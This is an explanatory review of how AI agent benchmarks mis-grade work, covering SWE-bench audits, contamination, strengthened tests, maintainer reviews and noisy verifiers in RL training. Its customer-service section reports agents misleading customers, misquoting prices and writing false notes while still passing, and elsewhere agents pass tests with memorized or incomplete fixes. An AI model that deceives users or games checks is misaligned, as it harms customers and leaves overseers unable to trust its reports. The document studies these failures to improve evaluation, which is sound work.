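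The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and flawed tasks are more likely to be among them. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* and say that an estimate for all 500 tasks would need a representative sample. The 82 flawed tasks found in the audit are 16.4% of the benchmark, so at least that share is flawed. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which means the leading agent was failing about 95 tasks. Most of those could have been flawed, so any further rise in the score would have been hard to interpret.

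### Leaked answers

Some models pass these flawed tests anyway because their training data included the answers, a problem called contamination. The tasks come from public projects, and developers train models on public code.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The patch may have deserved to pass, but the pass is a poor measure of skill because an equally capable programmer who didn't know Django's later history would probably have failed.

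To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out memorized details. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of another fix when prompted with the task's ID. OpenAI presents these as examples, not as an estimate of how much of the benchmark each model has memorized.

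*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much contamination affects scores by removing the tasks it identifies as contaminated. The scores of the ten leading submissions fell by up to 11.8% of their original value on SWE-bench Verified, and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, which covers more programming languages. On Verified, the fall was over 20% for tasks rated at one to four hours of work and under 10% for shorter ones. These figures depend on how well the method detects contamination. Wu and colleagues say this rests on assumptions about what a model's output reveals and when its training data ends. Developers can also screen tasks themselves. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic left tasks with signs of memorisation out of its headline SWE-bench scores for Claude Opus 4.7.

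Contamination and bad tests need different remedies. Wu and colleagues note that a new task can have weak tests, and that a solution can leak even when the tests are strong. Moving to a newer benchmark therefore helps only with contamination.

### The replacement had similar faults

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in a post on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

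OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, investigator agents explored each project and ran its tests, and a researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

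The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little, which can let an incomplete fix pass. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The agents may have chosen it less often because a missing check produces no failure for them to investigate. The engineers' count is not an independent check on the filter, because they saw only the tasks it had flagged and could consult its analysis after forming a first opinion. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

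A model can also pass a broken task. If 34.1% of the tasks were broken, only 65.9% were sound, so a model that passed 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may have been incomplete fixes, and others lucky guesses or remembered answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The errors therefore push scores both up and down, and OpenAI's audit doesn't show whether 80.3% was too high or too low.

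### Passes that stronger tests reject

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for false passes among 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified. A model wrote plausible but wrong patches for each task, then wrote tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

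UTBoost, an earlier method of adding tests, rejected only 105 of the same patches, or about 1%. Estimates of false passes therefore depend heavily on how thorough the added tests are. Added tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that those for 53 tasks depended on details of the reference solution. They corrected those tests before reporting the 19.8%. When they instead kept the original tests for those 53 tasks, the rejections fell to 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

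Even a reproducible difference may not settle whether a patch is wrong. In one Django task, 25 patches failed the new tests because they didn't convert a database password to text. The original tests used only passwords that were already text. The patches are wrong if the fix should handle a password stored as a number, but someone could reasonably consider that case outside the task.

Wu and colleagues describe another audit, PatchDiff, in which this uncertainty was large. It covered 877 passing patches from three agents, and 260 of them behaved differently from the reference solution on some generated input. Researchers examined 77 of these 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. The share of wrong patches in that sample could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%.

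A more direct check is to damage a correct solution and see whether it still passes the tests. Zhang and colleagues did this with DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, by removing one block of changes from each correct fix. On 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete fix still got full marks. This shows which tests need repair, but not how often agents submit patches with such gaps.

### Failed attempts at computer use

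Outside programming, the clearest figures for wrong failures come from a July 2026 audit by Dong and colleagues of 150 failed attempts. Two AI models labelled every attempt. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. According to the final labels, the benchmark caused 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%). The evaluator had rejected good work in 16 of these cases, and the task was broken in the other 7.

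| Benchmark | Failures audited | Good work rejected | Broken tasks | Share of failures that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena (workplace software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench (live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same rate for different reasons. WebArena's rules rejected good answers, including a correct list of five books. AssistantBench's tasks use the live web, where one agent ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. WorkArena's evaluator checks specific records in one controlled system, which probably explains its better result, but with only 24 attempts, its true rate could be as high as about 12%.

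The labels are uncertain too. On the 104 attempts that all four labellers reviewed, individual labellers attributed between 7.7% and 20.2% of failures to the benchmark. With screenshots, one of the AI models found 14 good attempts that the evaluator had rejected, but without them it found only 8.

The audit sampled no passes, so it provides no estimate of false passes. It also doesn't give the false-negative rate, *b* (the share of good work that fails), because that depends on how much good work passes. Suppose an agent passes 30 of 100 attempts, all correctly, and 10.7% of the 70 failures are good work. About 7.5 of its 37.5 good attempts failed, so *b* is 20%. If the agent had passed 70 attempts instead, the same 10.7% would imply a *b* of about 4%.

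Lù and colleagues had experts label passes as well as failures, so both error rates can be measured. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that 79.0% of the passes on WebArena were correct, but only 53.8% of the successful attempts passed. WebArena therefore recorded about 68% as many successes as there really were (53.8 / 79.0). The same calculation gives 92% for WorkArena. WorkArena's verdicts were more accurate in both studies, but this is weak confirmation because Dong and colleagues took 93 of their 150 attempts from the earlier collection.

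Wrong failures can be hard to notice because people tend to blame the agent first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a set of tests for software that agents rebuild from old code or written requirements. Its developers found 28 defects in the tests, and in all but one case they had initially blamed the model. Of these defects, 24 failed good work and 2 passed bad work. The imbalance may partly reflect where they looked, since people are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than an expected pass. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), physicists and reviewers had to read agents' trajectories and output files to discover that 9 of 168 attempts had been wrongly marked as failures.

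### Errors that shift scores and errors that reorder agents

Whether errors of this size change conclusions depends on how evenly they affect the agents. An evaluator with the same error rates for every agent can give badly wrong scores and still rank the agents correctly, provided *J* is positive. A task that no agent can pass lowers every score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking either. The ranking changes only if errors affect some agents more than others, by enough to outweigh the real difference between them.

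Errors in Terminal-Bench 2.0 affected agents almost equally. Its developers had reviewed the tasks extensively before release, but Buchanan and colleagues still had to repair 28 of the 89. Of those 28 tasks, 57% had instructions that disagreed with the tests, 43% were affected by changes in outside software or websites, and 29% allowed too little time, memory or other resources. Some tasks had more than one defect. The repairs raised one agent's score by 12.1 points, according to the project's own team (Terminal-Bench, 2026), but barely changed the ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, with a 95% interval of 0.881 to 0.979.

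The repairs didn't help all agents equally. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most and rose three places. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for the weakest agents, which rarely solve hard tasks. The ranking stayed mostly the same partly because the 19 agents' scores were far enough apart.

The leaders on SWE-bench Verified were much closer together, with only 2.4 points separating the top five. The strengthened tests of Yu and colleagues lowered those five scores by 12.0 to 16.6 points. The correlation across the top 30 was 0.82. If we treat the 500 tasks as a random sample, a score of about 78% has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the order of the top five was doubtful even with the original tests.

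Uneven errors can also come from the software that runs the evaluator. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many agents through one shared system. HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two harnesses, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, scores were 13 points lower with the general harness, which might suggest that general-purpose agents do much worse on specialised work.

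The grading caused the gap. τ-bench grades an attempt only if the conversation ends with the agent transferring the customer to a person or the simulated customer sending a stop signal. The general harness often sent a closing message and exited without receiving that signal, so the grader ran on only 51% of its attempts, compared with 98% for the specialised harness. HAL recorded the ungraded attempts as failures. When Liu graded them from the saved records, the general harness's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the two harnesses tied. The regrading reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings among the 27 runs.

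Some of the recovered passes don't show useful work. Most came from tasks where the correct final database is the same as the original, so an agent can pass by changing nothing. HAL applied the same lenient rule to the specialised harness, so the corrected comparison is fairer. On tasks that required a change, the pass rate rose less, from 28% to 33%, but all 23 recovered passes on those tasks included the required change.

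HAL's stored trajectories had another fault that could mislead a judge or reviewer. The grader carries out the reference actions to find the correct end state, and the software added them to the agent's list of actions. Liu found such actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of those records, the complete correct sequence appeared even though the agent had made no tool calls. HAL's maintainers confirmed the problems and added warnings within five weeks, but the archived results remain unchanged.

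Regrading old attempts can also change rankings. When Liu applied τ²-bench's revised airline criteria to 800 saved attempts, 77 verdicts changed and two models swapped places. In the telecom section, the regrading software misread the format of four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without an error message. A correct and publicly announced fix to the banking section moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Comparing an old score with a new one therefore requires knowing which version of the grader produced each.

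Model judges' error rates can vary even more from agent to agent. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), one judge's false-positive rate on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 7.5% to 95% across 35 agents.

Applying the same time limit to every agent can also affect their scores unequally. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one harness than another. Buchanan and colleagues closed most of that gap by allowing up to 32 times as much time. The failures recorded under the normal limit were correct if the agent was meant to work quickly, but they were little evidence of whether the slower agent could eventually do the work.

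### Sampling passes as well as failures

Measuring both kinds of error requires a random sample of recorded passes and another of recorded failures, taken separately for each agent. Reviewers should judge the work without seeing the recorded verdict. If *p* is the recorded pass rate, *x* the share of sampled passes that are wrong, and *y* the share of sampled failures that are wrong, the estimated true success rate is

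*t* = *p*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *p*)*y*.

The false-positive rate is then *px* / (1 − *t*), and the false-negative rate is (1 − *p*)*y* / *t*. For example, suppose an agent passes 60% of its attempts, and 15% of its passes and 15% of its failures are wrong. Its true success rate is 57%. The score is only 3 points too high because the errors mostly cancel, but the false-positive rate is 21% and the false-negative rate is about 11%. Someone who audited only the failures would have concluded that the score was 6 points too low.

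Auditors also need to sample work that looks sound. In a separate check of the Terminal-Bench audit method, reviewers examined all 34 tasks in a random sample from another benchmark, including those the AI auditors had not flagged. They confirmed that 12 of the 14 flagged tasks were defective, but also found a wrong reference answer, inconsistent grading and other faults that the auditors had missed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) included a similar check. Two of its authors reviewed 30 items that the AI reviewers had not flagged. One found 3 items that the task left open to interpretation, and the other found 1. They also reviewed 15 patches labelled as false passes; one agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed on 12.

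Attempts without a grade should form a separate group. *NFTBench* (2026) counted 11 ungraded attempts, out of 3,195 in total, as failures. This barely affects the overall result, but 8 of the 11 came from a single model. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has a better rule, which is to report the result twice, counting all the attempts it can't score as failures and then as successes. The same approach works when reviewers can't decide whether a patch is correct.

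If reviewers made no mistakes, having them check a sample of 200 passes and 200 failures from the agent in the example would put its corrected score within about 3.6 points of the true score 95% of the time. The difference between two such agents would have a margin of error of about 5 points. That is precise enough to check whether a 13-point gap like HAL's is real, but not to rank five agents separated by 2.4 points.

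## Whether work that passes is work people can use

Even if every test in a programming benchmark were accurate, a pass would mean only that the agent had fixed the reported bug and kept the old features working. The software's maintainers may still refuse a change that works, because they have to read the code, extend it and answer for it. Advocates of expert review think this happens often enough to make test scores a poor guide to useful work. Supporters of tests can reply that the remaining faults are mostly a lack of polish, which a second draft would fix.

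### Asking the maintainers

In March 2026, METR had four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written changes to their projects, The Decoder reported. Five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the changes as attempts at 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers where each change came from. For each one, they either accepted it or requested revisions, gave their main reason, and rated how close it was to something they could merge.

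The maintainers reviewed these mixed in with 47 human-written changes that the projects had once merged, and accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. They rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the ones they rejected needed little more work.

METR treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect from these reviewers and divided the models' scores by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. Dividing by 68% is the correction for error rates described earlier, with a *J* of 0.68, and it assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good changes and never accept a bad one. If they accepted 5% of bad changes, the corrected score would be (0.34 − 0.05) / 0.63, or 46%.

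The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The 34% would adjust to 62% at the low end of that range and 42% at the high end. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the human changes, because the projects already contain them. That would have raised the 68% and lowered the models' adjusted scores.

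On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Before adjustment, maintainers accepted roughly 4 in 10 of the AI changes that passed, compared with nearly 7 in 10 of the human ones. METR concludes that about half of passing changes would not be merged even after adjustment, though the share calculated from these averages is slightly lower, at 42%.

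The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so that figure may partly reflect one reviewer's strictness.

### Why maintainers refused passing code

Maintainers could say that a change didn't properly fix the issue, that it broke other code, or that the code was poor, for instance too long or out of line with the project's conventions. If the fix doesn't work, the tests gave a false pass, and better tests could catch it. If the code works but is badly written, the pass was correct, and the maintainer wanted something the tests don't measure.

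How much test results and code quality improved varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't fix the issue. Where earlier models had failed, Claude Opus 4 often produced changes whose only fault was poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same test results, with 61 and 63 passing changes, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

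Broken behaviour probably explains only part of what the maintainers refused, so better tests could close only part of the gap. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one earlier check that found 12.75% of 251 changes by a GPT-4 agent were wrong despite passing, and another that found 7.8% of passing changes from three systems were wrong. The strengthened tests of Yu and colleagues rejected 19.8%, which is still less than half of METR's 42%. The comparison is rough because the agents and tasks differ.

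### A weaker finding about progress

METR also found that test scores had risen 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance. If that continued, benchmarks would overstate agents' usefulness more each year. But the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, the difference reverses. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and METR calls this evidence weak.

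The same caution applies to time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half its attempts. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length for either estimate to be precise, but the horizon was clearly much longer when judged by the tests.

### How far the study's limits weaken it

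Each agent had one attempt and no chance to revise it after review. Human programmers usually revise their work after comments, and the 47 human changes were the versions that projects had finally merged. This limits what the study can show about agents' abilities, and METR doesn't claim that agents are unable to write mergeable code. The study still shows that first attempts that pass the tests are often not mergeable. Many of the rejected changes also needed more than finishing touches. When METR counted every change rated at least 80% of the way to mergeable as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still roughly half their test scores.

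The age of the models is a bigger problem for anyone applying the numbers today. Coding agents have improved a great deal since Sonnet 4.5, and scores have risen on FrontierCode, which is meant to grade to a maintainer's standard. That benchmark uses different tasks and stricter criteria, so it can't show how much of METR's gap remains. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models on longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gains continued on tasks that a program can check. But when models designed new AI evaluations for METR, its staff considered none of them useful. The 42% is therefore out of date as an estimate for current coding agents, but in at least some fields there is still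 a gap between work that passes checks and work people can use.

Maintainers also reviewed the changes without the automated builds, tests and style checks that normally run on a pull request. METR told them only that the changes had passed tests. They may have been suspicious of code that was fine, or approved code that the missing checks would have stopped. The human changes went through the same process, so the adjustment removes some of this effect. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* examined 600 agent pull requests rejected in ordinary review and attributed 17% of the rejections to failed builds or tests. Most of METR's changes had also already passed the relevant tests, so the missing checks seem unlikely to explain a 24-point gap.

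Some of METR's choices favoured the agents. It deleted their leftover debugging files and asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a project might normally require. Overlooking missing tests may have made little difference. Only one in nine of the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied included a test of the performance it was meant to improve, and they found no association between including a test and being merged.

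METR's experiment has an advantage over records of real merges because the maintainers had to judge every change, whereas projects often reject work for reasons other than its quality. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes and attributed 17.3% to long inactivity and 5.9% to another pull request replacing the fix. Still, the comparisons of real agent and human pull requests cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* support the same general conclusion as METR's experiment.

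### One in 27, or most of 138?

METR calculated its headline gap by assuming that maintainers would refuse every change that fails the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing changes for 27 issues, and found a good change for only one issue (3.7%). This seems hard to reconcile with the audit in which OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks from the same benchmark.

The main reason for the difference is how each group chose its sample. OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR didn't choose its changes at random either. They came from a pilot and a later check, in only three projects. The models included weaker ones that also failed many fair tasks. With 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

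The two groups also counted different things. OpenAI counted flawed tasks, while METR counted changes that a maintainer would merge, which excluded correct but ugly code. An agent can write a bad change for a flawed task, so the share of flawed tasks is not the share of valid changes that the tests reject. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction about strengthened tests.

A rough calculation shows that both findings can be true. An agent that passes 58% of the benchmark's 500 tasks fails 210. Suppose these include all 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed. If the agent's changes work on half of those 82 and maintainers would accept 40% of the working changes, they would accept about 16 of the 210 failures, or 8%, which is well within METR's margin of error. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, but OpenAI's 82 alone make up 16.4%, so Epoch's estimate looks too low unless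 the two groups define a flaw differently.

Even a rate of 19% would only cut METR's gap from 24 points to about 12, because maintainers would then accept about 8 more attempts in every 100, or 12 after adjustment. That rate also wouldn't change how often they refused work that passed.

### Right results by improper steps

In customer service, a pass can hide a different problem. The final database may be correct even though the agent broke a rule or misled the customer on the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. Working at the travel technology company Amadeus, they ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times each, and had GPT-5 judge every conversation. A pass counts as corrupt if the agent fails any of six checks:

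- Its actions followed the company's policy.
- It described the policy accurately.
- It did what it claimed to have done.
- It reported prices, times and other data accurately.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's direct questions.

In one airline case, Mistral-Large-3 quoted $69 for a cabin upgrade without looking up the new fare. The customer agreed, the agent charged $209, and the run passed the test because the upgrade was the correct end state. In another, GPT-5 read that a customer was a regular member, then transferred the case to a human colleague with a note describing a "Gold member". This run also passed, since nothing in the database had changed.

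The table shows how scores fell when a pass also had to clear all six checks.

| Model | Retail: passed | Retail: passed without violations | Airline: passed | Airline: passed without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of passes were corrupt, depending on the model and the section. The extra checks also put Kimi ahead of Mistral in retail, reversing their original order, and lowered GPT-5's chance of passing the same retail task four times in a row from 58% to 24%.

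The definition is too strict for some purposes, because any violation, however small, disqualifies a pass. One of Kimi's violations was failing to mention the exception for cabin upgrades when it told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be changed. Claude Opus 4.5 used the same exception in the example at the start, where the test's designers wanted a refusal. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule ignores severity and suggest weighting violations by risk.

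Their case counts allow a narrower estimate that includes only breaches of policy in the agent's actions and decisions. The airline section has 50 tasks, each attempted four times. GPT-5 passed 120 of the 200 attempts, Kimi 96 and Mistral 80. On the narrower count, 11% of GPT-5's passes would be corrupt, 15% of Kimi's and 29% of Mistral's. This is probably too lenient, because it would exclude GPT-5's "Gold member" case, where the false note might have led a colleague to pay compensation that the customer wasn't owed.

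Other passes were accidental. Mistral promised a customer business-class seats for three people for an extra $474, mistaking the price per passenger for the total. The customer accepted, but the conversation ended before the agent did anything. The agent passed because the correct response was to leave the booking unchanged. The customer got neither the seats nor a truthful answer, so this is a false pass under almost any definition of success. Sometimes the agent was not to blame, because the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message.

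Judge errors don't explain the high rates. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 of them. They didn't report checking the passes it had cleared, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations, which could have made its 27% rate too low.

Sediqin and colleagues give the agent the benefit of the doubt when they check runs recorded as passes. They accept an answer of unclear origin if the task allowed a direct answer or if fewer than two of three model votes go against it. Every model they tested still had some passes with no traceable computation behind them, and the rate varied tenfold between models. An answer can be right without that trace, which may be enough for a client who only wants a correct total but won't be for an auditor who has to defend it.

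### What would settle the dispute

The dispute over coding agents is about how much work remains after a change passes its tests. A better study would randomly assign current issues to agents and human programmers, keep the projects' automated checks running, give both the same number of rounds of feedback, and record how many minutes the maintainer spent on each change. Supporters of tests would be right that a passing change is close to usable if most refused changes became mergeable after one short comment, but not if getting a change accepted took the maintainer as long as writing it.

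Measuring acceptance this way would take fairly little work, since about 50 changes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 40% and 68%. Researchers would then have to follow the merged changes for a year or so to see which ones people repaired or reversed. To distinguish a reversal rate of 5% from one of 10%, they would need about 430 merged changes in each group.

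Even that would leave out changes that maintainers refused for poor quality, because unmerged code has no later history. To find out whether those refusals prevent problems, a company would have to merge a random sample of working but badly written changes and track the problems they cause. In customer service, the equivalent would be to contact a random sample of customers some weeks after a recorded pass, ask what the agent told them, and compare their answers with what they were charged and received.

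## What wrong verdicts do to training

A wrong verdict on a benchmark misleads the people who read the score. In training, it also changes the agent, because the training program makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever passed. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does. One team reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, and its model still learned almost as well as with correct ones. Another added one systematic error to an otherwise perfect verifier, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The results are compatible because the teams tested different kinds of error.

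### One group of eight attempts

Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the version of RLVR described earlier. GRPO subtracts the group's average mark from each attempt's mark, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation to get the attempt's advantage. The program makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and attempts with negative ones less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

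Suppose again that two of eight attempts are correct. A single mistake by the verifier changes the advantages as follows:

| Verdicts | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | Both +1.73 | All six −0.58 |
| One wrong attempt passes | Both +1.29 | One +1.29, five −0.77 |
| One correct attempt fails | One +2.65, one −0.38 | All six −0.38 |

The false positive makes the program reinforce the wrong attempt as strongly as the two correct ones. The false negative makes it discourage one correct attempt as if it were wrong and reinforce the other correct attempt more strongly.

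False positives are especially risky on tasks that are too hard for the model. If all eight attempts are wrong, the model learns nothing from correct verdicts, because every attempt gets the same mark. If one passes by mistake, it gets +2.65, and the model learns only from that wrong verdict.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Rad and colleagues worked out what random errors do to this procedure. Good attempts earn an average mark of 1 − *b*, because a share *b* of them fail. Bad attempts earn an average of *a*. The difference is 1 − *a* − *b*, which is Youden's *J*. Subtracting the group's average from every mark leaves the difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation, σ, gives

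average advantage of good attempts − average advantage of bad attempts = *J* / σ.

The table above follows this rule. In its second row, one in six bad attempts passes, so *J* is 0.83 and σ is 0.48. The gap is therefore 1.72, down from 2.31 with perfect verdicts.

When *J* is positive, good attempts pass more often than bad ones, so training makes them more common. This can happen even if most passes are false. The weak agent in the earlier example had 90 false passes and 85 real ones, but its good attempts passed 85% of the time and its bad ones only 10%, so training on those verdicts would still make good attempts more common. When *J* is 0, the model drifts. When *J* is negative, training makes bad attempts more common. A verifier that passes 60% of bad attempts and 40% of good ones, for example, has a *J* of −0.2.

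If *p* is the share of attempts that are bad and η is the learning rate, then

rate of change of *p* = −η × (*J* / σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)².

The last factor slows learning when nearly all attempts are bad or nearly all are good. If the model never produces a good attempt, *p* stays at 1 however accurate the verifier is.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by using deliberately corrupted verdicts to train a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python. As predicted, accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

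In theory, any positive *J* eventually leads to the same accuracy as perfect verdicts, but it may take a long time. Late in training, cutting the remaining bad attempts to a tenth multiplies the number of steps by about three if the verifier never rejects good work, and by ten if it sometimes does. Real runs stop at a fixed budget, and many also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. According to Gupta and Joshi, the final accuracy under such a penalty depends on *J*, so more training may not close the gap with perfect verdicts.

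Their survey also reports that, at a *J* of 0.3 in the Python experiment, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean verdicts. The formula may partly explain the difference. For a model that succeeds 20% of the time, the same *J* gives an advantage gap of 1.26 if all errors are false negatives and 0.70 if all are false positives. Once the model succeeds more than half the time, false positives give the larger gap.

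### Training with reversed verdicts

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate wrong verdicts comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems, using an older method than GRPO. For a random share of questions, they reversed every verdict, so that wrong answers passed and right ones failed. With 40% of questions reversed, *J* was only 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with correct verdicts. At 50%, where *J* is 0, training failed.

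Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant of wrong verdicts. Its accuracy fell to 0 when the verdicts on 30% of questions were reversed, although a *J* of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning ability.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. When they reversed all the test results for a random 20% of groups, the score late in training stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% that the model reached with correct results, though the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. With 30% of groups reversed, the loss was about 2 points, and with 40% it was much larger.

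Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability *q*, the average advantage is 1 − 2*q* times the correct one, and this factor is again *J*. The team also chose new groups to reverse each time the model returned to a problem, so correct verdicts could outweigh wrong ones over several passes, whereas a faulty test would make the same mistake every time.

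Errors did more damage when they were scattered, varying between attempts in the same group, than when they affected the whole group alike. At an error rate of 10%, scattered errors lowered the best scores of two models by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while whole-group errors lowered them by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Many of these figures come from one or two runs. An error in part of a group changes which attempts score higher than others, so two verifiers with the same *J* can affect training differently. Lv and colleagues had expected scattered errors to be nearly harmless, which is why they reversed the verdicts for whole questions.

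### Learning or remembering

The maths results may reflect the models more than the rewards. Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen for using phrases such as "First, I need to", without checking any answers. Its accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model kept reconsidering its answers until it ran out of space. They conclude that training mostly draws out reasoning the model already knows. If so, wrong verdicts did little harm partly because the model had little to learn from correct ones.

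Random rewards can also appear to work. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the Qwen result to contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, but random and incorrect rewards produced small, unstable gains at best. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that contamination isn't the whole explanation. In its experiments, random rewards helped both Qwen and Llama on some tasks they were already good at, but not on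 tasks where they were weak.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar difference between models trained with wrong answer keys. Qwen models still improved on new problems after training on keys that were almost entirely wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had learned the wrong answers.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the answers in one such key were correct. An earlier study had built the key from answers a model had supposedly got wrong. Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than after training that rewarded it only for putting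 its answer in a box. Even a key with 10% wrong answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average across several benchmarks.

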